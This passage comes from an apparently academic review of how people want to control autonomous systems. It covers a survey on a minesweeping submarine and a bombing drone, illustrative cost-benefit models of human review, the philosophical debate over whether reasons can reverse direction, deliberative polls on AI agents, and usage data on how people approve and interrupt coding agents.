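The researchers had linked each feature to a value, but participants did not always make the same connection. The clearest example is video recording, the drone's most popular feature. The researchers included it mainly to provide accountability for bombings, but many participants wanted it for verification, to check that the drone had hit the right target or to settle a dispute. Others wanted to learn from the recordings and improve the drone.

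The study therefore doesn't show that 40% of participants put accountability first. The size of the mismatch is unclear. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say in their discussion that participants rarely mentioned accountability, but in their results they quote one who called the recordings important for accountability and describe others who thought the same. They also say that few participants disagreed with how the researchers had translated values into design choices. That is compatible with the mismatch, since a person can accept a feature without noticing that its designer meant it to serve a different value.

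The researchers and participants also differed over human-assisted decisions. The researchers had treated human control as valuable in itself, while participants mostly described it as a way to catch mistakes or hold someone accountable. In the American hiring experiment, by contrast, error rates hardly affected the value of a human review. Perhaps bombing makes people think about errors more than hiring does. But people's explanations can also be incomplete, and someone who simply feels that a person should decide may write about mistakes because that sounds like a better argument.

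### Comparing the two systems

The written reasons suggest that people want more human control over the drone than over the submarine. But 69% added some control to the submarine and only 28% chose human-assisted decisions for the drone, which seems to show the opposite.

This comparison depends heavily on what counts as the same amount of control. Nearly nine in ten of those who added control to the submarine moved the slider by a single step, so that the submarine would ask a human only when it was uncertain. The drone task offered no step that small. If "human-assisted decision making" means that a human approves every strike, it matches the top two positions on the submarine's slider, which only 7% chose. On that reading, four times as many people wanted close control of the drone as of the submarine, which is consistent with their written reasons.

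The available features also differed. Human control was one of four for the submarine and one of seven for the drone. Only the drone could have a geographical limit or a camera, so participants could choose those forms of control instead of a human assistant. The standard machines' performance differed as well. The submarine had a 99% confidence level that an object was a mine, while the drone had hit its intended target 98% of the time.

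Participants designed the submarine first, so they may have been tired or practised by the time they reached the drone. The survey's information page, *autonomous systems study*, allows ten minutes for the submarine and five for the drone. Even with identical formats, the study couldn't have separated the effect of the bombs from the effect of the location.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues accept that they can't tell which of these differences caused the different choices, so they base their comparison mainly on the written reasons. This is sensible, but it means the 69% and the 28% are not evidence for or against their most interesting claim about context.

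### How consistent individuals were

The study reports one figure comparing the same people's choices for both tasks. Of those who chose no human control for the submarine, 23% chose human-assisted decisions for the drone.

Of the 31% of participants who gave the submarine no control, 23% chose human assistance for the drone, which is about 7% of all participants (0.31 × 23%). Overall, 28% chose human assistance for the drone, so the remaining 21 percentage points must come from the other 69% of participants. About 30% of that group (21 ÷ 69) therefore chose human assistance for the drone. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

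| | Human-assisted decisions for the drone | No human-assisted decisions for the drone | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No human control for the submarine | 7% | 24% | 31% |
| Some human control for the submarine | 21% | 48% | 69% |
| Total | 28% | 72% | 100% |

People who added control to the submarine were only slightly more likely to choose human assistance for the drone than those who did not (30% compared with 23%). In a sample of this size, the difference is probably not due to chance, but the correlation is only about 0.07, so a person's choice for the submarine barely predicts their choice for the drone.

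Even this weak link may not reflect a general wish for control. The people who gave the submarine no control include the 9% who barely touched any slider. If those 9% also chose nothing for the drone, about 32% of the rest of the group chose human assistance for it, and the link disappears.

The table also puts an upper limit on how many participants could have acted on the written reasons. Only 7% did so in the most direct way, which was to let the submarine operate alone and add human assistance to the drone. Others may have wanted a little control of the submarine and more of the drone. If human assistance means approving every strike, between 21% and 28% of participants chose closer control for the drone than for the submarine. The lower figure assumes that everyone who wanted to approve each detonation also chose human assistance for the drone.

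A weak correlation doesn't show that people responded to context, because careless answers or differences between the two tasks' prices and formats would also produce one. To separate these explanations, researchers could give some participants the same task twice. If people repeat their choices for the submarine but change them for the drone, the change is more likely to be about the drone.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend studies that use exactly the same format for different technologies, and studies that use different formats for the same technology. They also suggest a similar study in countries that are military partners of Australia. Nobody seems to have published any such studies since.

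## How the same reason can support opposite choices

Some Australian participants cited the context as a reason to control the armed drone more closely, and others cited it as a reason to let the minesweeping submarine operate on its own. We can understand such answers in three ways, and the same reason supports opposite choices only in the third. People may use the word "context" for different facts, such as the empty water around the submarine and the town under the drone. They may have the same fact in mind, such as a weak radio link, but expect it to cause different problems for each machine. Or they may expect the same consequences for both machines but count them in favour of control for one and against it for the other.

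### One word for different facts

Someone might want close control of the drone because people live below it, but little control of the submarine because it works deep underwater. Both reasons are about where the machine operates, and both choices could follow from the rule that machines need more control when they could hurt more people.

A small calculation shows how one rule can produce opposite choices. Suppose a machine makes a wrong decision with probability q, and a wrong decision that goes ahead does harm H. A human reviewer catches a wrong decision with probability c, and each review costs k, in the same units as the harm. Without review, the expected loss per decision is q·H. With review, it is q·(1 − c)·H + k, because some errors still get through and the reviewer's time costs something. Review is therefore worth having when

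q·c·H > k

The numbers below are invented.

| | q | c | H | q·c·H | k | Is review worth having? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submarine in empty water | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| Drone over a town | 0.02 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 50 | 1 | Yes |
| Submarine in a busy harbour | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 25 | 1 | Yes |
| Drone over an empty desert | 0.02 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

Review is worth 200 times as much for the drone over the town as for the submarine in empty water, because the drone makes twice as many mistakes and each one does 100 times as much harm. If the machines swapped surroundings, review would be worth more for the submarine.

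People can roughly follow this rule without doing the arithmetic. Someone who follows it should want a human to check the submarine once it works in a busy harbour. If she would still leave it alone there, danger to people can't be why she treats the two machines differently. The Australian participants never saw either machine in the other's surroundings, so their answers can't show which participants would have passed this test.

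### What the rule leaves out

Under the rule, a human is useful only for catching mistakes, but some people seem to want a human involved for other reasons too. In the American experiments, how often a hiring system made mistakes hardly affected the appeal of human review, and many people still chose the human pilot when the autonomous drone was safer.

One way to include such views is to add a term r, the value someone places on a human decision even if it corrects nothing. Review is then worth having when

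q·c·H + r > k

Suppose engineers improve the drone until it makes only one wrong decision in 10,000. Then q·c·H falls to 0.0001 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 0.25, the same as for the submarine in empty water. Someone who cares only about mistakes would now let both machines work alone. Someone who thinks that only a person should decide to kill might set r at 2 for the drone and 0 for the submarine, and would still want a human to approve every strike. Her reason applies only to the drone, since the submarine doesn't decide to kill anyone, so it doesn't support opposite choices for the two machines.

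Concerns about dignity and responsibility could both contribute to a person's preference for human control of lethal strikes, but they lead to different designs. If the person objects to a machine deciding who dies, only a human decision before the strike will satisfy them. If they mainly want someone to answer for the deaths, a named commander and a good recording might be enough.

The rule also treats all harms and costs alike, whoever bears them. But the military pays for the reviewers, while residents suffer from the mistakes. A resident who ignores the military's costs will want review whenever it does any good, even if she and the commander agree on every probability.

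### One fact with two effects

Remoteness is a harder case because it can be the same for both machines. Suppose the radio link is weak wherever they operate. The submarine would have to surface and wait for an answer before each detonation, so asking permission becomes more burdensome. Nobody could call the drone back after launch, so it becomes more important for an officer to check the mission beforehand. The invented figures below compare the benefit of a check with the burden it imposes.

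| | Good radio link | Weak radio link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving each of the submarine's detonations | Worth 2, costs 1: approve | Worth 2, costs 5: don't |
| Approving the drone's mission before launch | Worth 0.8, costs 1: don't | Worth 50, costs 1: approve |

The weak link leaves the value of the submarine's check unchanged but raises its burden from 1 to 5. For the drone, the burden stays the same because the officer gives approval on the ground. The value of that approval rises because the weak link prevents the operator from stopping mistaken attacks later, most of which could have been stopped over a good link. So "it's too remote" can be a valid reason both to give the submarine more freedom and to restrict the drone.

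The two checks in this example are different forms of control, and that difference alone can create an apparent reversal. A weak communications link is a reason against live approval of the drone's strikes too, but a reason for a geographical limit or a check before launch. If a survey offers only one scale for "human control", one participant may be thinking of live approval and another of a geographical limit. Remoteness would then seem to reduce support for control in one and increase it in the other, even though they might agree about every form of control if the survey asked about each separately.

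When a link fails completely, live approval isn't an option, so the question of how much people want it doesn't arise. McKeever and Ridge (2007) point out in *Turning on Default Reasons* that no fact can be a reason for someone to do what she can't do. A participant who writes that the submarine is too far away for a human to help may be describing what is possible, and might want more control if engineers could provide it.

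Even the number of people nearby can have two effects. Compare the bombing drone with a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a town. The bombing can wait for an officer, but the missile can't, and every second of delay puts the residents in danger. Let N be the number of people nearby, h the harm per person from a wrong decision, and d the harm per person from waiting for a human. Review is then worth having when

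N·(q·c·h − d) > k

Suppose the drone's earlier harm of 5,000 is made up of 50 units of harm to each of 100 people. If waiting does no harm, each additional person raises the net benefit of review by 0.02 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.5. Suppose the missile defence makes a wrong decision only once in 1,000 decisions, and waiting does 0.2 units of harm per person. Each additional person then changes the net benefit of review by 0.001 × 0.5 × 50 − 0.2 = −0.175, which is a reduction.

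A person who reasons like this will cite the crowded town as a reason for more human control of the drone and for less human control of the missile defence. Her reason is reversed, and the effects of N have opposite signs, as the interaction model requires of a reversal. Yet in both cases her aim is to protect the people in the town.

The household-robot study may offer a real example, since the same remote operator who could read the address on a parcel could also keep a lonely mother company.

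Philosophers distinguish between basic and derivative reasons. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a teaching handout by the philosopher Selim Berker, roughly defines a derivative reason as a feature that matters because it gives an action some further feature. That further feature is the basic reason. Remoteness is a derivative reason here. It matters because it makes permission hard to obtain or a weapon hard to stop, and each of those features always counts the same way.

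### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent defender of *moral particularism*, thinks that reasons can change direction in a deeper sense. Particularists hold that good moral judgement does not depend on principles, while *generalists* hold that it does. Dancy supports particularism with the *holism of reasons*, the doctrine that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason for the opposite.

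Dancy's standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, concerns belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy stresses that the appearance then gives you no reason at all to believe the thing is red, rather than a reason that is outweighed by a stronger one. He makes the same claim about actions. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if you want to protest against a law that interferes in private life.

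*Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) distinguishes between changes in a reason's weight and changes in its direction. On one reading of the philosopher W. D. Ross, a promise is always a reason to do what was promised, but the strength of that reason depends on the situation. On this view, danger to bystanders could always favour human control of drones, strongly in a bombing raid and weakly in a minefield. Dancy's holism allows the same danger to favour less human control in some situations, without requiring a further consideration that always counts the same way.

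The burden of deciding may be one reason that can support opposite choices. Suppose someone wants a human to approve each air strike because that person would then have to live with the decision. She also wants a machine to draw lots when two equally ill patients need the last ventilator, because otherwise a person would have to live with that decision. She expects the burden to be heavy in both cases, but she thinks someone ought to carry it for an air strike and no one should have to for the ventilator.

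Berker compares reasons to forces. In Newton's theory of gravity, two bodies attract each other with a force that depends only on their masses and the distance between them, so a third body adds its own pull without changing theirs. If gravity worked as particularists think reasons do, a third body might turn the attraction between the first two into repulsion. Particularists also deny that any finite formula describes how separate reasons combine into a verdict. Berker objects that if reasons vary in both these ways, it becomes unclear what it means to call something a reason for an action.

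Survey researchers see only the total, such as a rating of 7 out of 10 for desired control, and have to infer what each reason contributed. The interaction model treats the rating as the sum of these contributions. If people combine their reasons in some other way, a feature's effect can change sign even though no single reason has changed direction.

### What generalists reply

One reply is that Dancy's examples state only part of the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) attributes this view to Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz. A promise made under threat may give you no reason to keep it, but on this view the full reason to keep a promise is that you made it freely, and that always favors keeping it. The woman in the ventilator example could also state her reasons more fully, so that no single reason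 supports opposite choices. She wants somebody to carry the burden of air strikes because it makes people careful about decisions they could get wrong. With the ventilator, the patients are equally ill, so care can't improve the decision and the burden would only hurt the doctor.

Dancy answers that the extra conditions aren't part of the reason. If you promised to help a friend move house, your reason to go is the promise. The fact that nobody threatened you is an *enabler*, a condition that allows the promise to count, rather than a further reason to go. In his view, combining the reason with its enablers only guarantees that the combination contains a reason somewhere. He also warns that the list of conditions may have no obvious end.

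One reply to this worry about length, included in Berker's handout, is that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any one of Dancy's cases. If the same is true of drones and submarines, a designer could work with a rule that lists them all, but if every new machine adds to the list, the rule will be of little use for the next machine.

McKeever and Ridge defend generalism differently. They argue that even if reasons change direction, they may do so according to principles. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives their reading of Immanuel Kant as an example. Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action if it is compatible with Kant's basic moral law and counts for nothing otherwise, so a principle describes exactly when happiness is a reason. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would be accidents. Generalists answer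 that this depends on what goodness and rightness are, which holism doesn't settle.

McKeever and Ridge also criticise Dancy's idea that some reasons "arrive switched on". On this view, pain normally counts against an action without further explanation, and counts in favour only if something switches it, for example if the pain is part of an athletic achievement. They argue that the metaphor marks no real difference, because needing an enabler is equivalent to being open to defeat. For example, one rule for missile defence might require human approval when people are nearby unless waiting would kill them, while another might require it when people are nearby provided that waiting would not kill them. The two rules demand the same control in every situation, so no survey could show which of them someone holds.

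The dispute matters less for machine design than it may seem. Dancy accepts that if a feature counts in favour of a choice in one case and against it in a similar one, some other difference between the cases must explain this. Generalists want to include that difference in the reason itself or in a principle, and Dancy doesn't. Whichever side is right, an engineer who wants to know when people would accept an unsupervised drone has to find that difference.

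### Which explanation fits the evidence

The simplest explanation, that people used one word for different facts, fits the Australian answers best. Participants often wrote that human control is necessary when the stakes are high and less important when they are low. This reasoning explains their choices without a second effect or a change of direction.

But the evidence is thin. The researchers did not ask what participants meant by context, and no participant saw the two machines with the same number of people nearby. The household-robot study gives some support to the idea that one fact can have two effects, but that support comes from only 21 people. None of the surveys or experiments described so far shows a reason switching from supporting a choice to opposing it while its consequences stay the same. None was designed to find such a reason, so Dancy's view remains possible for these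 preferences.

Wheeler and colleagues estimated a single effect of trust for nine domains, but an average like this can't rule out opposite effects in different domains either, because they could cancel out.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would describe several systems using exactly the same sentences. It could include the submarine, the bombing drone, the missile defence and a civilian system such as a delivery drone. Each description would contain one sentence from each of these pairs, chosen at random:

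- "About 500 people are usually within one kilometre" or "Usually nobody is within one kilometre".
- "The radio link often fails for several minutes" or "The radio link works reliably".

Four systems and four combinations of sentences make 16 descriptions. Each participant would read all 16 in random order, perhaps over two sessions, and rate separately how much they want prior approval, a veto, a geographical limit and later review for each one. Separate ratings would prevent a preference for a different form of control from being mistaken for a reversal.

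Participants would also estimate how often the system makes mistakes, how many people a mistake would hurt, how likely a human is to catch it, and what harm a delay would do. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) explains why such questions matter. In these experiments, people are randomly assigned information to read, which affects their beliefs and, in turn, what they do. If the information doesn't change their beliefs, we learn little about whether those beliefs matter. If most people already assume that nobody is near a submarine, reading that nobody is there won't change their ratings, even if they care a lot about bystanders.

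Finally, participants would explain some of their ratings in writing. For each explanation, two coders would record which fact the person cited, what consequence they expected from it, and whether it made them want more human control or less. Coders could not use "context" as a code and would have to specify which part of the context the person meant. The researchers would keep each person's answers together to count how many people cited the same fact as a reason both for wanting more control and for wanting less.

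A second group would get the same descriptions, plus figures for mistakes, harm, the chance that a human catches a mistake, and the harm from delay. These figures would be the same for every system. The three explanations then lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Effect of having 500 people nearby | Effect when the figures are the same for every system | What one person writes about two systems |
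| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word for different facts | More control of every system | More control of every system | "People live there" and "Nobody is there" |
| One fact with two effects | More control of some systems, less of others | The reversal disappears | "A mistake would kill them" and "Waiting would kill them" |
| The reason changes direction | More control of some systems, less of others | The reversal remains | The same fact and the same consequence, for opposite choices |

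The researchers need the second group because they can't randomly assign beliefs in the first. People who expect delays to be deadly may also differ in other ways, such as how much they trust the armed forces. The figures won't convince everyone in the second group, so the researchers should ask its members for their estimates as well.

Some apparent reversals will be careless answers. To find out how many, participants could rate a few descriptions twice, some days apart. Suppose that when people are nearby, 12% of participants want more human control of the drone but less of the missile defence. If 10% switch direction when they rate the same drone again, carelessness could explain most of that 12%.

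A reversal that remained after all this would be the best evidence so far that, in people's judgements about machines, the same reason can count for a choice in one context and against it in another. Generalists could still suggest a consequence that the researchers did not measure, such as the burden on the person who decides. The researchers could then add a sentence about that burden to every description and run the study again.

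## What people conclude after information and discussion

Most people in the surveys and experiments above answered alone, after reading a few lines about a machine. Someone who has never used an AI agent may not know that it can ask before it pays a bill, so her answer depends partly on what she imagines an agent does. The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling* in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they had more information and more time.

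### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers survey a sample chosen to represent the public and give participants balanced briefing material about a set of proposals. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and put questions to a panel of experts. Then they answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys but does nothing in between. The estimated effect of the event is

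effect = (T2 − T1) − (C2 − C1)

where T1 and T2 are the participants' average answers before and after, and C1 and C2 are the control group's. Suppose support for agents that pay bills rises from 40% to 55% among participants, and from 40% to 45% in the control group because of a news story. The event then added 10 points, assuming that participants would otherwise have changed as much as the control group did.

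To learn whether the briefing or the discussion changed people's minds, organisers need to survey participants between the two, because a control group can't show which one did. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a 2017 South Korean poll that included such a survey. Participants were asked whether to resume building two nuclear reactors before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session.

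*DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that large changes of opinion are not unusual in deliberative polls and that participants also learn about the subject. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues held one on the use of AI in refugee reallocation, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses, according to the abstract on the *Science and Technology* page of Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. The Swiss respondents who put prisoner release among the least acceptable uses had only a one-line description, and a briefing might have softened some of their answers. However, people who support using AI in a parole decision do not necessarily support letting it make the decision.

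### The industry forum on AI agents

In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Its partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*. They were open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as asking for approval before finalising an action.

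Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. People in both countries preferred agents that adapt to their culture, but they wanted to tell the agent their norms rather than have it infer them from their location or language.

Neither account gives ratings for individual proposals before or after the discussion, so it is unclear whether the safeguards persuaded most of the cautious participants or only a few. The accounts also don't compare Americans with Indians on the riskier tasks.

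The safeguards also protect against different risks. If an agent asks before it sends a payment, the user can stop the payment, but the agent has already read her bank statements. Approval probably also works better for money than for medicine, because most people can check the amount and recipient of a payment, but few can tell whether a dose is right.

### A new preference or a missing condition

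A person can oppose an agent that moves money by itself and welcome one that asks first without having changed her mind. To find out whether participants changed their minds, the organisers would have to ask about both kinds of agent before and after the discussion. The table gives invented levels of support for an agent that handles a financial task.

| What happened | Before, no approval step | Before, with approval step | After, no approval step | After, with approval step |
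| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first question left out a condition | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| People warmed to agents in general | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Discussion convinced people that approval helps | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |

Every row goes from 30% without approval to 60% with it, so no one could tell the three cases apart by those two figures alone.

The idea that participants warmed to agents in general fits the published accounts least well, because both report that openness to risky tasks depended on safeguards. Neither account establishes whether participants would have accepted those tasks with the same safeguards at the start, but other evidence suggests that many would have. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, some respondents wanted an agent to ask before committing them to something, even though they had no briefing or discussion. The most likely explanation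 is therefore that a question about "agents for financial tasks" omits a condition many people already care about, though discussion may have made more of them think of it.

If that is right, low support for AI in medicine or finance in a one-off survey may partly reflect opposition to an agent that nobody checks. The preference would still depend on context, since people want an approval step for a bank transfer but might not want one for a packing list.

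### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public input on AI, asked over a thousand people about agents in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues. The organisation's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that when an agent handles money, suggests medical actions or organises family logistics, about eight in ten preferred one that asks before acting, even if this makes it slower. Because the question mentioned that the agent would be slower, the answer is more informative than agreement that human control is important. But the published findings include no matching figure for low-stakes tasks, so they can't show that people want to be asked because the stakes are high.

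Respondents also wanted ways to correct mistakes after they happen. Of those who use AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error, and three quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes were very important. An agent that asks permission for everything would not meet these demands, because a user can approve a mistake.

Trust varied by region. In Asia, 31.9% said they trusted AI companies and fewer trusted government, whereas Europeans trusted public institutions more than companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says that the oversight people ask for often correlates with whether their society trusts companies or public institutions, but it gives no figures for this. African and Middle Eastern respondents trusted AI moderately and still strongly wanted human oversight, so wanting control isn't always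 a sign of distrust.

These regional results are rough. A later round included 1,103 people in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, and the Collective Intelligence Project says it was not a nationally representative poll. The published findings on agents also give a single figure for each question, so they don't show whether taking part changed anyone's answers.

### The October 2024 Meta forum

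In October 2024, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on agents with nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Another 1,033 people formed the control group. The lab recruited each country's sample separately and treats the forum as five independent deliberations (*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025).

CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises 19 proposals that participants considered. Participants preferred to choose actively what an agent remembers about them, rather than having memory on by default or being asked only once. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and they were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without telling them. They found it more acceptable for an agent to help someone with a real-life relationship if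 the other person knows about it. The user's approval would not be enough to meet this last condition, which protects the other person.

The forum also made some beliefs about AI more favorable and others less so. Fewer people agreed afterwards that AI will make people feel less lonely. But fewer also agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents help people become more creative. These changes could alter how much control people want, since someone who no longer thinks proactive agents are intrusive has one less reason to restrain them.

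Two summaries of the forum differ on whether participants' support for agents that remember earlier conversations was conditional on safeguards. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported such agents, "especially if" transparency and user controls are in place. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* uses "as long as" instead. The first wording implies that many people would accept an agent's memory without these safeguards, while the second implies that they would not.

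### Two panels of experts on an autonomous weapon

Verdiesen and Dignum (2023) studied experts rather than members of the public in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*. They invited 33 people who knew about autonomous weapons, of whom 14 took part in two online panels and 12 gave usable answers. The 14 included researchers, policymakers and people from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, industry and an NGO.

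The experts considered an armed drone that protects soldiers while they clear improvised bombs from a road. The drone detects movement behind a rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. The experts ranked six options by how acceptable they were, discussed the values at stake, such as safety and accountability, and then ranked the options again. The table gives the combined rankings, with 1 as the most acceptable.

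| What the drone does when it recognises the threat | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns the soldiers and does nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Identifies three opponents by their faces with 99% confidence, then asks the commander's permission | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Identifies three opponents by their faces with 99% confidence, then attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
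| None of these options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The discussion changed only the order of the two options in which the drone attacks without asking. Before and after it, the experts preferred every option that leaves the decision to a human over these two. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes what people find acceptable, but their evidence is weak. The study had no control group, most participants said they had not changed their ranking or had not meant to, and with 12 people, one or two inconsistent answers might swap two neighbouring options.

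In the second ranking, facial recognition made the drone less acceptable when it needed a commander's permission to attack, but more acceptable when it attacked automatically. One possible explanation is that a commander can check the target anyway, so facial recognition adds little except worries about privacy, which one participant raised. Without a commander, facial recognition is the only check on who the people are. The panels were far too small to establish this explanation.

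Even participants with expertise disagreed about what the figures meant. A computer-vision expert thought 99% confidence was too uncertain, while military participants thought it made the drone more reliable. The Australian participants judged a submarine with the same 99% threshold, and most of them probably knew less about image recognition than the expert or the military participants. Verdiesen and Dignum warn that non-experts might well rank the options differently.

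### Who takes part and who sets the questions

A deliberative poll takes much more time than a survey, so many people drop out or never start. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that 1,068 people answered the poll's first survey, 570 were in the participant and control groups, and 271 completed the survey after the deliberation. People who stay may be more interested in AI than those who leave. In the 2024 Meta forum, participants and controls had similar backgrounds and attitudes to AI at the start. This makes the estimated effect of the event more credible, but both groups could still differ from the rest of their country.

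Even a perfectly representative sample is no longer typical of the public after it deliberates. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes this point about the method in general, describing the result as a hypothetical public will, which assumes a better-informed public than the real one. After the Meta forum, the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Their later answers are a better guide to what experienced users want than to how most people would react to a new agent.

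The organisers also decide what people discuss. For the industry forum, outside academics and organisations checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, which reduces the risk of one-sided information. But the set of proposals can still be narrow even if the briefing is balanced. If participants can choose only between kinds of medical agent, their support for an approval step doesn't show that they want a medical agent at all. The Australian design tasks had the same limitation.

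The Collective Intelligence Project vetted the briefing, advised the forum and developed its own sixth Global Dialogues round in close partnership with the forum. The agreement between the forum and Global Dialogues about permission is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected studies would be.

Company sponsorship is also a concern. Before the industry forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab wrote in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* that the forum would "improve product market fit" by showing companies what users want from agents. A company with that aim has good reason to want honest answers about which safeguards would make people use its agents, but less reason to ask whether it should build agents. Meta, which wants to sell personalized AI, wrote in its summary of the 2024 forum that the results broadly support "a vision for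 personalized AI".

Sponsors can make such results easier to check. Meta has promised to disclose how it uses the results and is supporting independent researchers who will evaluate the data, though they too depend on its support. A better test would be to put the same proposals to a panel with no company behind it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on Colorado's AI law in October 2025, and its report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, names no company partner. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. But it dealt with algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and healthcare, so it can't be used to check the results about agents. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of governments as well as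 AI companies.

### Whether changed views last

The Stanford lab says that its industry forum can provide "durable steers", but it reports no later survey of the participants. Answers given at the end of an event may reflect arguments that are still fresh, or a wish to agree with people one has just met. To find out whether the changes last, the lab would have to survey participants and controls again, for example after six months. It has planned calls with people from past Meta forums, but these are meant to tell them what the company did with the results.

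The lab has announced another industry forum for 2026. If it recruits new people, the results could show whether public opinion has changed, but not whether the 503 participants from 2025 still hold the same views. Some of those participants will have used agents in the meantime, and being asked for approval many times a day may change their views on approval more than the discussion did.

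## What people do when they use autonomous systems

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, provide the most detailed record of how people control AI agents in daily use. Many request permission before they change a file or run a command. Their logs can record whether the user approved each action, let the agent run or stopped it, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say they would do.

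### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models from late 2025 and early 2026. Many were with its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default requires the user to approve each action. Users can turn on automatic approval of all actions and can interrupt the agent while it works. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

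| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The heaviest users may have wanted to give the agent more freedom from the start, so experience may not be the cause of these differences. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the figures in February averaged about five sessions a day.

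An independent dataset shows a similar pattern of interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to log their work on public software projects. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns. Much more often, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure, which they did after about 46% of prompts.

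The two sources differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, but in SWE-chat it asked for it in only about 3% of turns. The developers whose sessions are in SWE-chat aren't typical users, though. *AgentLogs* (2026), which describes another dataset, points out that they had to install a logging tool and save its records with their code, which favours successful sessions.

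### A different form of control, or less of it

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves each action can reject a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when it goes wrong. She has moved from in the loop to on the loop, and if she also corrects finished work, she is using later review. This may be a sensible use of her attention, since approving 50 harmless steps could leave her too tired to notice a harmful one.

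The published averages can't show whether the users who approve everything automatically are also the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run on automatic approval and nobody interrupts them. If all sessions have the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60% of sessions to produce the overall rate of 9%. In that case, some users would have given up supervising while others supervised more closely.

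SWE-chat provides some evidence against this. In 41% of its sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept, yet users objected about as often in these sessions as in the others. So they were still checking the results when they left nearly all the writing to the agent. But these sessions are defined by who wrote the code, so some of the users may still have approved every action by hand.

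Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of supervision. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to provide missing technical context or corrections, but 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

People may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of these changes in the first half of their active period and 36.8% in the second half, when they also wrote fewer comments. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is a more likely explanation than well-founded trust. However, the agents may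 have improved during the year, leaving reviewers with fewer faults to comment on.

A high approval rate also doesn't show how carefully people review requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code. If 93% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%. But the rate would also be 93% if only 86% of requests were harmless and half went to perfect reviewers and half to people who approve everything.

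### Differences between tasks and between people

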